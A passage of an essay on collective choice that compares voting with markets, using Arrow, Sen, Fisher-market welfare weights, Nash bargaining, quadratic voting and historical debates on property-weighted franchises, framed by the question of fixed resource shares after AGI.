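Voters also know that they are helping to decide for everyone, and may choose differently for that reason. Buchanan's example is someone who votes for prohibition and still visits a bootlegger. Such choices can be consistent. A business owner might put up a billboard while competitors have them, but vote for a law that takes everyone's down, because no individual purchase could achieve that.

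Voting also divides responsibility. A voter can stay at home and let others decide, and suffers no identifiable loss from a careless choice. Buchanan therefore doubted that votes that seem public-spirited always are. Someone who votes for a project that will not benefit them may be thinking of the common good, or may not have thought about its cost.

Markets also offer finer choices. A shopper who wants more bread can buy slightly less of something else, but a voter usually has to choose one option and reject the others. Buchanan argues that if shoppers had to spend their whole income on a single good, as voters have to put their whole vote on a single option, most goods would disappear from the shops. He accepts that much of the difference arises because many collective decisions are all-or-nothing whatever the procedure.

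Voting coerces minorities in a way that buying does not. People who lose a vote have to live with the result, whereas a dollar spent on bread still buys bread even if most people prefer cake. The exception is goods that are only worth producing on a large scale. If too few people want such a product, its maker will stop producing it, and the remaining customers are almost in the position of outvoted citizens.

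These five differences would exist even if everyone had the same income. The sixth is that people usually have equal power as voters but unequal power in the market. Buchanan insists that this is an inequality of power, not of freedom, because he defines freedom narrowly as the absence of coercion. By that definition, a person who cannot afford any land is as free as a large landowner.

Buchanan separates how power is distributed from how choices are made, which is his most useful idea for thinking about fixed resource shares. A society could divide resources equally and then let people trade, which would combine the flexibility of a market with roughly equal influence.

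Buchanan thought that a society had to vote on whether to redistribute, and how much, and should then vote on which matters to leave to the market. If resource shares stay fixed through the arrival of AGI, the first decision happens by default.

### Reading intensity from money

A common argument for markets is that they register how much people want things, which a simple vote does not. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay $10 for option A, and Chloe would pay $50 for option B. A majority vote picks A by two to one, but adding up what each person would pay picks B by $50 to $20.

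If Chloe really wants B five times as much as Ana or Ben wants A, the vote seems to have produced the wrong result. But she might be willing to pay more just because she is richer. A person's willingness to pay is the strength of their desire divided by how much a dollar matters to them. The table gives both quantities in the same made-up units of well-being.

| | Strength of desire | Value of a dollar | Willingness to pay |
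|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben, each | 10 | 1 | $10 |
| Chloe, if she cares more | 50 | 1 | $50 |
| Chloe, if she is only richer | 10 | 0.2 | $50 |

If Chloe cares more, option B produces 50 units of well-being and option A produces 20. If she is only richer, B produces 10 and A still produces 20. The bids are $10, $10 and $50 in both cases, and the votes are also the same, so nobody could tell from them which case they were in. Majority rule picks A in both cases, which produces less total well-being if Chloe cares more, while adding up the money picks B, which produces less if she is only richer.

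The bids do show that a deal is possible. Chloe could pay Ana and Ben $15 each to accept B. They would get more than A was worth to them, and she would pay $30 for something worth $50 to her, so everyone would gain however rich she was. But the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed preferring an option whenever the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. If Chloe bid more only because she is richer, and she gets B without paying, Ana and Ben lose 20 units of well-being between them while she gains 10. Arrow also notes Tibor Scitovsky's finding that Kaldor's test can favour both x over y and y over x.

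Arrow denied that one person's strength of desire could be meaningfully compared with another's. If he was right, the two versions of Chloe do not differ in any way that a social choice rule should consider. But money would then also fail as a measure of intensity, because there would be no common scale of intensity.

Bids are a better measure of how strongly people want something when those people are about equally rich, though even then a dollar may matter more to someone who is ill or has children to feed. They are least informative when wealth is very unequal. If one of the world's 56 richest adults outbid someone from the poorer half, that would be almost no evidence of a stronger desire. Some voting schemes, such as quadratic voting, try to record intensity by making each extra vote cost more than the last, but they have the same problem if people pay with their own money.

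### Do markets escape Arrow's theorem?

Arrow applied his theorem to markets as well as voting, writing after the proof that "the market mechanism does not create a rational social choice." Some defenders of markets nevertheless treat the theorem as a problem for voting. Boettke and Leeson, for example, use it against democratic planning and market socialism in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*.

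Under textbook conditions, competitive trading leads to an efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But there are many efficient outcomes, and which one people reach depends on their endowments, meaning what they own before trading starts. If Ana starts with nine-tenths of everything and trades with Ben, they will reach a different efficient outcome than if Ben had started with nine-tenths. The trading does not show which starting point was better.

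Arrow gives the example of a tax on a single product. In theory, abolishing it and adjusting incomes could make everyone better off. But many adjustments would do that, and they favor different people, so society needs a way to choose among them. Arrow also sees no reason to consider only changes that hurt nobody, unless the existing distribution has some special moral claim.

To measure total output, an economist needs prices to add bread to wine, and prices usually depend on who has the money. Two societies with the same vineyards and bakeries may value their output differently if one has a few very rich wine drinkers and the other has more equal incomes.

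A better defence of markets is that they do not need a rule that works for every set of preferences. Economists usually assume that people care only about their own consumption and prefer more to less. If there were only one good, this assumption would be enough to escape the theorem. Everyone would rank social states by how much of the good they got, and society could, for instance, rank those states by total output and break ties in favour of equality.

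With two or more goods, people can disagree about how much bread a glass of wine is worth, and Arrow's impossibility result mostly holds again. Arrow thought this followed directly from his general theorem, but in 1957 Julian Blau found an error in the theorem's original statement. Le Breton and Weymark describe an exception, a rule for two people due to Kim Border that satisfies Arrow's conditions when people have ordinary tastes for private goods.

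Border's rule ranks outcomes in which both people consume something highest, followed by those in which only the first person does, then those in which only the second does, and finally the outcome in which neither does. When both people consume something in every outcome being compared, the rule always follows the second person's preferences. The second person is not technically a dictator, because the first prevails in some comparisons involving outcomes in which someone consumes nothing. If those outcomes are excluded, every rule that meets the other conditions has a dictator. This is generally true even if everyone has identical tastes for their own consumption.

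Results are more mixed for rules that only have to choose among the feasible outcomes, not rank every outcome. Le Breton and Weymark report that in some models of exchange, Arrow's consistency requirement imposes no restriction, and rules that meet his other conditions are easy to construct. In this sense, a market can be said to escape the theorem. A market also uses information that Arrow's independence condition excludes, because prices reflect how much of one good people would give up for a little more of another.

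Buchanan's more basic objection to Arrow was that we should not expect a society of separate individuals to have consistent preferences. In a companion article, quoted in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), he wrote that voting and the market both rest on a philosophy that "presumes no social utility". He thought inconsistent collective choices might even be a good thing when people disagree about basic aims, since making them consistent could mean coercing the minority. This is a reasonable answer to Arrow, but it defends voting as much as it defends markets. Someone who excuses markets from producing a consistent ranking cannot fairly hold majority cycles against democracy just because they are inconsistent.

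### When people care what others do with their share

The efficiency of markets also depends on the assumption that people don't care about each other's private choices. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) begins by objecting that majority rule can be illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most of your neighbours would prefer white. Sen then asks what happens if at least two people each have the final say over one such matter.

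In his example, a prude and a lewd person share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person's first choice is for the prude to have to read it, and their second is to read it themselves. If each decides about their own reading, the lewd person reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. But both prefer the prude reading it to the lewd person reading it, so the social preference is circular, as Econlib points out. Letting people decide their own affairs can therefore conflict with the principle that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers.

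The same thing can happen with property. Suppose two people each own half of an untouched planet. Each slightly prefers to build on their own half, but cares much more about keeping the other half wild. Whatever the other owner does, each does better by building, so both halves fill with buildings. Fixed shares and complete freedom to use them have led to an outcome that both owners like less than leaving the whole planet wild.

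The obvious remedy is a contract in which each owner promises not to build. Many critics of Sen argue that a right to decide something includes a right to bargain it away. Two owners can probably reach such a deal if a court will enforce it, but millions would find it much harder because each would be tempted to let the others make the sacrifices. Sen himself suggested that liberty may depend less on the choice of rule than on people learning to respect one another's personal choices.

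People could also agree to ignore preferences about other people's affairs, but they would first have to agree on which affairs those are. Arrow compares a man who dislikes factory smoke on his land with one who dislikes the existence of heathens in Central Africa. Most people would count only the first objection, but Arrow insists that this is a value judgement, which cannot be derived from a formal theory. An objection to how another owner treats animals or digital minds might resemble either case.

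Contracts also favour people with money. A rich owner who dislikes a neighbour's plans can pay the neighbour to drop them, while a poor owner who dislikes them just as much cannot afford to, but could vote for a law against them.

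## How wealth becomes weight in a market outcome

In simple market models, we can calculate how much more a rich buyer's wishes count than a poor buyer's. One of the simplest is the Fisher market, named after the economist Irving Fisher. It has a fixed supply of goods and a set of buyers, each with a budget of money that has no use except to buy those goods. *One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) defines its equilibrium by three conditions: no buyer spends more than their budget, each buyer gets the bundle they like best at the going prices, and every good with a price above zero sells out.

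### Two buyers and two goods

Suppose a market has two buyers, Ann and Ben, and one unit each of two goods, X and Y. Each buyer's utility is how well off they are by their own preferences. From an amount *x* of X and *y* of Y, Ann would get a utility of 2*x* + *y*, and Ben would get *x* + 2*y*. Either of them would have a utility of 3 if they owned everything.

Suppose Ann has 0.9 of the money and Ben has 0.1. The equilibrium prices are 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y. At these prices Ann gets 3 units of utility per unit of money from either good, so she is willing to buy both. Ben gets 1.5 per unit of money from X and 6 from Y, so he buys only Y, and his 0.1 pays for 0.3 of it. Ann's 0.9 pays for exactly what is left of both goods.

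| | Budgets of 0.9 and 0.1 | Equal budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of X and Y | 2/3 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Ann buys | All of X and 0.7 of Y | All of X |
| Ben buys | 0.3 of Y | All of Y |
| Ann's utility | 2.7 | 2 |
| Ben's utility | 0.6 | 2 |

Ben gains from trade in both cases. With a tenth of each good and no trade, his utility would be 0.3, so trade doubles it. Ann's utility would be 2.7 with or without trade, so Ben gets the whole gain. His utility is still less than a third of what it would be with equal budgets.

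Ann and Ben would also have budgets of 0.9 and 0.1 if they owned nine-tenths and one-tenth of each good, whatever the prices. If AI multiplied the supply of both goods by a thousand and these shares stayed fixed, Ann would have 2,700 and Ben 600, still a ratio of 4.5 to 1.

Ann's larger budget doesn't change the result until it is more than twice Ben's. Up to that point, her extra money only raises the price of X, which Ben doesn't want much, and each of them still gets 2.

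### The total that a market maximises

In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found a formula for the equilibrium of such a market. It is the allocation that makes this total as large as possible:

*B*₁ log *u*₁ + *B*₂ log *u*₂ + … + *B*ₙ log *u*ₙ

Here *B*ᵢ is buyer *i*'s budget and *u*ᵢ is that buyer's utility. According to *Matching Markets* (2021), when utilities are linear, as Ann's and Ben's are, the equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximise this total. Each buyer also gets the same utility in every equilibrium. The formula works for other utilities too, if doubling everything a buyer gets always doubles that buyer's utility.

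Giving a buyer slightly more of a good raises the total by the extra utility multiplied by *B*ᵢ/*u*ᵢ. Since *u*ᵢ/*B*ᵢ is the buyer's utility per unit of money, this increase equals what the buyer would pay for the extra amount. The total is therefore largest when each good goes to whoever would pay most for a little more of it, as happens in the market. Ann gets 3 units of utility per unit of money, so Y, which gives her 1 unit of utility, is worth 1/3 of a unit of money to her. Ben gets 6 units of utility per unit of money and 2 from Y, so Y is also worth 1/3 to him, and they share it at that price.

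With budgets of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives about 0.84 for the unequal outcome, in which Ann has 2.7 and Ben 0.6, and 0.69 for the equal outcome, in which each has 2. With equal budgets, the unequal outcome scores 0.24 and the equal outcome still scores 0.69. Changing the budgets reverses the ranking even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Because of the logarithms, the change in the total depends on the percentage change in each buyer's utility. A 1 percent gain for Ann adds as much to the total as a 9 percent gain for Ben. Ann counts as nine people in the sense that if nine people with her tastes and Ben's budget took her place, they would together get exactly what she got.

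The formula describes the result of people spending their own money. Nobody in the market chooses these weights or tries to maximise the total. A defender of markets can accept the formula and still argue that the budgets are fair.

### Negishi's weights

In 1960, the economist Takashi Negishi proved the more general theorem that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, as *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains. Each person's weight in this sum, called a welfare weight, is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of consumption, which is the extra utility they would get from a little more to spend.

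An extra dollar usually matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the rich usually get larger weights. How much larger depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, someone who consumes ten times as much has ten times the weight. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of consumption, the same person has a hundred times the weight.

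Ann's Negishi weight is only twice Ben's, although she has nine times his money. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/6, because a unit of money gives Ann 3 units of utility and Ben 6. The weights are nine to one in Eisenberg and Gale's formula, which adds up logarithms of utility. Negishi weights also depend on the scale used to measure utility. Multiplying Ann's utility numbers by ten would cut her weight to a tenth without changing what she gets. The weights can therefore show that a market favours someone only if people's utilities are comparable, which Arrow denied.

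Climate economists use Negishi weights in models that divide the world into regions. These models often look for the policy that maximises total utility, and with equal weights they would recommend large transfers from rich regions to poor ones, regardless of the climate. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang avoided this in 1996 by adjusting the weights in every period so that an extra dollar added the same amount to the weighted total in every region. If utility is logarithmic and one region consumes twenty times as much per person as another, an extra dollar gives twenty times as much utility in the poorer region, but each person in the richer region has twenty times the weight, so no transfer raises the weighted total. The method is convenient for studying carbon prices separately from inequality, but the model cannot be used to judge whether the existing distribution is good, because the weights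 were chosen to make it look optimal.

Negishi's theorem gives the weights that correspond to a given endowment. The second welfare theorem states that any efficient outcome can be a competitive equilibrium if people start with suitable endowments and certain conditions hold, such as people liking mixtures of goods at least as much as extremes. In theory, a society could follow Buchanan's distinction and change who owns what without giving up trade. In practice, taxes on wealth or income also change how much people work and save, and the theorem does not account for this.

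### Markets that start equal

If everyone starts with the same budget, no buyer envies another, meaning that no one prefers another buyer's bundle to their own. Everyone could have afforded everyone else's bundle, so if Ben preferred Ann's, he would have bought it. Everyone also does at least as well as they would with an equal share of every good, since they could have afforded that too.

Varian (1974), in *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, calls an allocation fair if it is efficient and free of envy. Equal budgets achieve both. Ann's bundle is worth 2 to her and Ben's would be worth only 1, and Ben likewise values his own at 2 and hers at 1. With budgets of 0.9 and 0.1, Ben's bundle is worth 0.6 to him and Ann's would be worth 2.4. But unequal budgets don't always cause envy. If Ann has one and a half times Ben's money, each still gets their favourite good and neither wants to swap.

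Some economists give less weight to the envy that unequal budgets cause. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (2017) counts envy as "justified" only when the person who feels it has the larger budget, on the view that people with larger budgets deserve better bundles. By this standard, Ben's envy of Ann is not justified. That may be reasonable if Ann earned her larger budget by working longer hours, but it is much less convincing if she inherited it.

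In a 1981 thought experiment, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin used a similar market to define equality. Shipwreck survivors on a desert island auction its resources among themselves, each starting with the same number of clamshells to bid with. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* describes how they keep dividing the lots and changing their bids until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. As with Varian's equal budgets, nobody then prefers another person's bundle.

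The survivors could also avoid envy by taking identical slices of everything, but some would get vines they don't want and others too few. For Dworkin, the auction also shows what an equal share is. Whether a stretch of beach is equal to a field depends on how much other people want each, which the bids reveal. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* points out that defending markets on grounds of equality is unusual, since people more often blame them for inequality.

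Equal budgets do not make people equally well off. *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021) gives an example in which one person gets 99 times as much utility as another from the same amount of a resource. If they split the resource equally, the first has 49.5 units of utility and the second has 0.5. They would be equally well off only if the second person got 99 percent of it. Someone with a severe disability might similarly need far more than an equal share to live as well as others do.

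Dworkin nevertheless argued for equality of resources over equality of welfare, partly so that people would bear the cost of their own expensive tastes. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) summarises the aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People may end up richer because they work harder or save more, but they should not be richer because they were born with more talent. "Endowment" here includes inborn abilities as well as property. Dworkin proposed to deal with disability and lack of talent through taxes and payments modelled on the insurance people would have bought if they had not known how they would fare.

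Varian's and Dworkin's markets use the same kind of exchange as the one in which Ann gets 2.7 and Ben 0.6. Someone who objects to that result can therefore accept the market and object only to the unequal budgets. To defend the result, Ann would have to show why she should start with nine times as much as Ben. It would not be enough to show that every trade was voluntary, because trades are also voluntary when budgets are equal.

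### Bargaining from unequal positions

The competitive model also assumes that buyers take prices as given, which is unrealistic for someone with nine-tenths of the money. Suppose instead that Ann owns nine-tenths of each good, Ben owns one-tenth, and they bargain over a trade. Ben will accept any deal that leaves him with at least 0.3, and Ann can get 2.85 if she bargains hard enough.

John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. This gives 2.775 for Ann and 0.45 for Ben. Ben still gains from the trade, but less than he would at competitive prices.

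*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) applies Nash's bargaining solution to a struggle over the long-run future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if most habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to control the first AGI, and the winner will get everything. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so a side with a 20 percent chance of winning has an expected payoff of 20 if it fights.

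A compromise can do better for both because they care most about different things. The welfarists could, for example, begin by removing insects that the ecologists hardly value. Tomasik assumes that if the welfarists get *W*, the ecologists can get up to 100 − *W*²/100. Maximising the product of the gains gives these results:

| Ecologists' and welfarists' chances | Expected values if they fight | Values after Nash bargaining |
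|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 percent | 50 and 50 | 63 and 61 |
| 80 and 20 percent | 80 and 20 | 89 and 33 |

Both sides gain from both bargains. In the 80–20 case the weaker side gains more, about 13 points against 9, but it still ends up with much less. The welfarists want the same things and bargain by the same rule in both cases, and only their chance of winning a fight differs.

A Nash bargain can also weight each side by its bargaining strength. Each side's utility is raised to an exponent that represents its strength, and the bargainers choose the deal that maximises the product. If both sides would get nothing without a deal and the strengths are Ann's and Ben's budgets, this is the same problem as maximising Eisenberg and Gale's total, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The equilibrium of a Fisher market is therefore also a Nash bargain in which each side's weight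 is its budget.

Resources only partly determine how well people achieve their aims. Tomasik imagines one group that wants as many paperclips as possible and another, half as powerful, that wants staples. They would normally split resources two to one. But if the staple makers know how to fit paperclips inside their staples, they can offer to do so in return for more than a third of the resources. Someone with modest aims may also be satisfied with a small share. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants a single immortal copy of themselves, which would take almost none of a galaxy's resources. Fixed shares in a much richer world might be good enough for such people, at least as far as their own lives are concerned.

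Tomasik concludes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", however much people would like everyone to have an equal say. That is true when the alternative to a deal is a fight. A law that gave both sides equal standing if talks failed would make the 80–20 case more like the 50–50 one. But whoever enforced the law would need enough power to make the stronger side obey, so Tomasik's point would still apply to them.

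### Buying votes at a quadratic price

Quadratic voting charges people for votes on decisions that bind everyone, such as whether to go to war. People can buy as many votes as they like for or against a proposal, but *v* votes cost *v*² dollars, so one vote costs $1 and ten cost $100. The money then goes back to the voters in equal shares.

The price is meant to make people reveal how much they care. Suppose a voter would pay *W* dollars to get their way and thinks that each extra vote raises the chance of winning by *p*. An extra vote is then worth *pW*. Each additional vote costs more than the last, and the marginal price for someone with *v* votes is 2*v*. The voter stops buying when 2*v* = *pW*, so *v* = *pW*/2. If everyone has the same *p*, votes are proportional to willingness to pay.

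Posner and Weyl (2015), in *Voting Squared*, give an example with thirty people. A project is worth $1,600 to each of ten people, costs another ten $800 each, and costs the last ten $400 each. Under majority rule it fails by 20 votes to 10, although the gains are larger than the losses. If *p* is 1 percent, the people in the three groups buy 8, 4 and 2 votes each, so the project passes by 80 votes to 60. Everyone then gets $28 back. For the people with the least at stake, this is more than the $4 each spent on votes but far less than the $400 each loses from the project.

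Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, prove that only quadratic pricing always picks the side with more total value when all voters agree on *p*. If *v* votes cost *v*³, someone who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes. As the price gets steeper, the result approaches one person, one vote. If each extra vote costs nearly the same as the last, people who care slightly more buy vastly more votes, and the voter who cares most decides the outcome alone.

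Voters will not all have exactly the same *p*. In an earlier paper, *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, Lalley and Weyl (2014) found that when one side is clearly ahead, someone with extreme views on the other side may buy enough votes to overturn the result alone. A larger electorate is less likely to contain such a person, so quadratic voting is close to efficient in large groups, where "efficient" means that the side with the greater total willingness to pay wins.

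With logarithmic utility, a dollar matters a tenth as much to someone who is ten times as rich. If two people want an outcome equally strongly, it is worth ten times as many dollars to the richer one, who therefore buys ten times as many votes. Those votes cost a hundred times as much money and take up ten times as large a share of the richer person's wealth. The result depends on the sum of each person's wealth multiplied by the strength of their desire, so this is a property-weighted vote that also takes account of how much people care.

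How much this matters depends on whether rich and poor disagree. Suppose ten people are each ten times as rich as ninety others, and all hundred care equally about a decision. If rich and poor split the same way, wealth doesn't change who wins. If the ten all want one thing and the ninety all want another, the ten win by 100 votes to 90.

Posner and Weyl argue that the rich would not have too much power under quadratic voting, because they are often on both sides of an issue and the price rises steeply for anyone who tries to win alone. The Italian politician Silvio Berlusconi could have spent €2.5 billion, about half his fortune at the time, and bought only 50,000 votes, less than 0.2 percent of those cast in an Italian election. His wealth actually helped him win elections in other ways. Quadratic voting would also send some of the money that rich people spend on influence to the poor instead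 of to advertisers.

The steep price limits a rich voter's influence only if people cannot share the cost of their votes. If Berlusconi had secretly divided his €2.5 billion among a million accomplices, each could have bought 50 votes, giving him 50 million votes instead of 50,000. In *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting*, Georgescu, Fox and colleagues (2024) consider collusion the system's most worrying weakness.

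Posner and Weyl also argue that the rich could not use quadratic voting to take money from the poor. Suppose a plan would take $1 from everyone in the poorer half of the population and give $50 to everyone in the richest 1 percent. Each rich person would spend at most $49, which buys seven votes. For each rich person, fifty poorer people would lose $1, and if each of them spent 25 cents on half a vote, together they would cast 25 votes against the plan.

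But the same reasoning makes it hard to move money from rich to poor. The rich lose every dollar the poor gain, so the poor get no advantage from being more numerous or needing the money more. Posner and Weyl accept that quadratic voting would redistribute only as far as people care about the distribution or want insurance against becoming poor. If neither motive were strong, quadratic voting would tend to preserve existing resource shares.

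### Equal voting credits

Quadratic voting can work without money. As in Dworkin's auction, each person gets the same number of credits, but here the credits can buy only votes, not land. People divide their credits among several decisions at the quadratic price. Lalley and Weyl's 2018 paper models credits of this kind. It assumes that society has distributed them fairly, for example equally, and cites Varian's work on fair allocation for the idea.

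A voter with 100 credits who cares equally about two issues can buy about 7 votes on each. Someone who cares three times as much about the first issue would spend 90 credits on it and 10 on the second, buying about 9.5 and 3.2 votes. Wealth plays no part, but because the credits have no use outside voting, they measure only how much a person cares about one issue compared with the others on the list.

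That loses some information. If there is only one yes-or-no decision and credits cannot be saved, everyone with an opinion has a reason to spend all their credits, so they all buy the same number of votes and the result is the same as majority rule. Someone who cares strongly about every issue also has no more influence than someone who cares a little about each. Posner and Weyl therefore expect "smaller efficiency gains" from credits than from money, though still a large improvement on majority rule. Letting people save credits for later elections would recover some of the difference.

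Lalley and Weyl cite numerical work which found that quadratic voting in small groups rarely loses more than a few percent of the greatest total value voters could get from any outcome, while one person, one vote can lose nearly all of it. When votes cost money, this value is measured by willingness to pay, which gives more weight to rich people's desires. If equal credits let the ninety poorer voters defeat the ten richer ones, the outcome is worth less in total willingness to pay, but it produces more total well-being if everyone cares equally. Some of the efficiency that credits appear to lose is therefore only the extra weight that money gave to the rich.

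Another way to remove that weight is to charge richer people more. Posner and Weyl suggest charging people a fraction of their income that rises with the square of their votes. If the charge were instead a fraction of wealth, and utility were logarithmic in wealth, someone ten times as rich as another person would pay ten times as much for the same number of votes, and the two would buy equal numbers if they cared equally. A charge based on income is easier to collect, but it would undercharge owners whose fortunes grow without producing much taxable income.

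Credits also stay equal only if people cannot sell them. A poor voter might reasonably prefer a month's rent to a slightly larger say over foreign policy, and a rich voter would be happy to pay it. Both would gain from the sale, just as Ann and Ben can both gain from trading X and Y. But after enough sales, voting power would again depend on wealth, and people who had sold nothing would have less influence than before.

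## The arguments for equal votes and for weighting by property

How much say each person ought to have is a moral question, and people have argued about it in much the same terms since at least the seventeenth century. Markets with unequal budgets and elections with equal credits can both work as their designers intend, so studying how they work cannot settle the question.

### The landowner's fixed stake

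In October 1647, after Parliament had defeated Charles I in the first English Civil War, members of its army met at Putney, near London, to debate a proposed constitution. One clause would have distributed seats in Parliament by number of inhabitants. In county elections at that time, a man could vote only if he owned land worth at least 40 shillings a year. Commissary-General Henry Ireton suspected that the clause meant a vote for every man, and opposed it. The *Extract from the debates at the General Council of the Army, Putney* records his speeches, which contain this argument:

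1. Parliament decides what happens to land and everything else in the kingdom.
2. Landowners and members of trading corporations have a "permanent fixed interest" in the kingdom, because they cannot take their livelihoods abroad. Other people can leave if they dislike the laws.
3. Only people with a permanent interest should choose the lawmakers.

Even if all this is true, it supports a property qualification for voting but not weighting votes by property. Ireton pointed out with approval that a man with 40 shillings a year had as great a voice as one with £10,000. Forty shillings was £2, so if votes had been proportional to income, the richer man would have had 5,000 times as many.

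Ireton's claim that owners are the people who cannot leave was already doubtful in 1647. Commissary Nicholas Cowling mentioned a tanner in Staines who was worth £3,000 but had no vote, and another in Reading who had a vote but was worth only three horse skins. Today wealth is often easier to move than people, who need another country to let them in. Ireton himself said that a man's money "is as good in another place as here", so by his own test most financial wealth would not count as a permanent interest. And if a decision binds the whole world, as some decisions about AGI might, nobody can leave, so everyone has a permanent interest.

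Colonel Thomas Rainborough thought that property was the wrong test. The poorest man in England, he said, "has a life to live as the greatest he", and owes no strict obedience to a government he had no voice in setting up. Ireton replied that a foreigner who settles in England has to obey English law without having agreed to it, and can go home if he objects. This is a good objection to the idea that laws bind only those who consent to them, but poor Englishmen had no other home, and the law could take more from them than money. Thomas Rainborough complained that the army did not conscript freeholders, so when gentlemen quarrelled, poor men had to kill one another for them. Major William Rainborough added that the law could take hold of his person, which mattered more to him than his estate.

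Ireton also feared for property. If people had a natural right to vote, he could not see why they would not have the same right to take whatever food or land they liked. Colonel Nathaniel Rich warned that people without property outnumbered owners by five to one and might lawfully vote to make all estates equal. Thomas Rainborough answered that God had already forbidden theft. Maximilian Petty, who also supported the wider franchise, said that people had formed governments to preserve everyone's property, so giving everyone a voice was the way to protect it. Neither answer deals with Rich's case, because a lawful redistribution is not obviously theft. A better answer is that a constitution can limit what a majority may take without denying anyone a vote.

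Rich suggested a compromise that would give the poor some representation but less than an equal voice. Rainborough called it "a fine gilded pill", since the poor might choose many members and still be outvoted every time. Roughly the same thing happened to the third class of Prussian voters two centuries later.

Even Petty was willing to exclude servants and people who lived on alms, arguing that they depended on other men's will and would be afraid to displease them. The secret ballot has since removed much of that fear. The fear could return in another form if AGI ended most paid work and people lived on payments that a government or a few owners could stop. Taking away their votes would make them even more dependent, so it would make more sense to secure the payments.

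### Power in proportion to stakes

Ireton thought that a person either had a stake in the country or did not. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), treat stakes as a matter of degree. They propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it, meaning how differently the available options would affect their interests.

Much of ordinary life already follows this principle. Towns decide local questions, and individuals decide what to believe and where to live. National elections give citizens equal votes, which is appropriate if their stakes in the main political questions are about equal. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that when stakes are clearly unequal, equal power disrespects people who have to submit to a majority that hardly cares about the result.

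They also prove a theorem about proportional voting. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) measure how well person *i*'s interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that rises with *I* at a decreasing rate, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off. In a vote between *x* and *y*, each person's weight is the absolute difference between *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) and *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)). If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the larger total of *f*(*I*) always wins, because each side's combined weight equals the amount of *f* it would gain by winning or lose by losing. Since these totals rank the options numerically, the results cannot form a cycle like the one in Arrow's foreign-policy example.

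Suppose a rich person's interests are at 100 under *x* and 81 under *y*, and two poor people's interests are at 4 each under *x* and 9 each under *y*. If *f* is the square root, the rich person's weight is 10 − 9 = 1 and each poor person's is 3 − 2 = 1, so *y* wins 2 to 1. Without the square root, the rich person's weight would be 19 and each poor person's would be 5, so *x* would win 19 to 10.

These numbers stand for well-being, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes by human flourishing, not money. Their principle supports property-weighted votes only if people's stakes grow in proportion to what they own. That is roughly true of a vote on how to divide the cost of a canal, but false when a decision threatens people's lives or basic rights. The poor have as much to lose in those cases as the rich, and are less able to pay for protection. The resident whose home was threatened by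 the Tulare flood had no vote, despite having more at stake than a company that stood to lose a crop. Poor people also have far more at stake than rich people in a decision about whether to cut food aid.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that their principle could give the poor more power than the rich, and point out that votes have been tied to wealth before. Old property qualifications were based partly on the belief that politics concerned only taxpayers. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not recommend weighting votes towards the poor, and say it is not obvious that this would be a good remedy in an unequal society.

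The main difficulty is that somebody has to measure the stakes separately for every pair of options. One might object that anyone who could do this would already know the best decision and would not need a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which side they are on. That is true, but they also want a theory of justice to define people's interests, and voters disagree about justice. An official who could set the weights could settle many votes in advance. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, argue that this way of weighting faces serious objections and defend one based on personal autonomy instead. Equal votes avoid the dispute over measurement, but they sometimes let a mildly interested majority defeat a minority with much more to lose.

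### Extra votes for knowledge

John Stuart Mill wanted almost every adult to have a vote, and some to have several. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he argued that when two people share an interest in a decision and disagree about it, the wiser person's opinion is worth more. Nobody can reliably say which of two individuals is wiser, but Mill thought one could tell with groups. He suggested that employers, foremen, bankers, graduates and members of the professions might each have two or more votes, if they had done their jobs successfully for perhaps three years. Anyone else, however poor, could earn extra votes by passing an examination.

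Mill did not think that giving some people extra votes would insult those with only one. He thought that denying people any vote treats them as if they don't matter, but that only a fool would mind others counting for more because they understood the subject better.

Mill called extra votes for property "entirely inadmissible, unless as a temporary makeshift." He accepted that richer people were better educated on average, but he thought that accident did much more than merit to make people rich, and that voters would come to hate the whole scheme if it rewarded money. He would still have let property owners who could already vote in more than one constituency continue to do so until a better test of education was available. He also held that people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else.

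More recently, Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right not to have important decisions imposed on them by incompetent voters, just as a defendant has a right not to be convicted by an ignorant or irrational jury. He argues that many voters are incompetent because a single vote is so unlikely to change the outcome that studying the issues isn't worth the effort. Governments might therefore test voters, or give more votes to those who know more.

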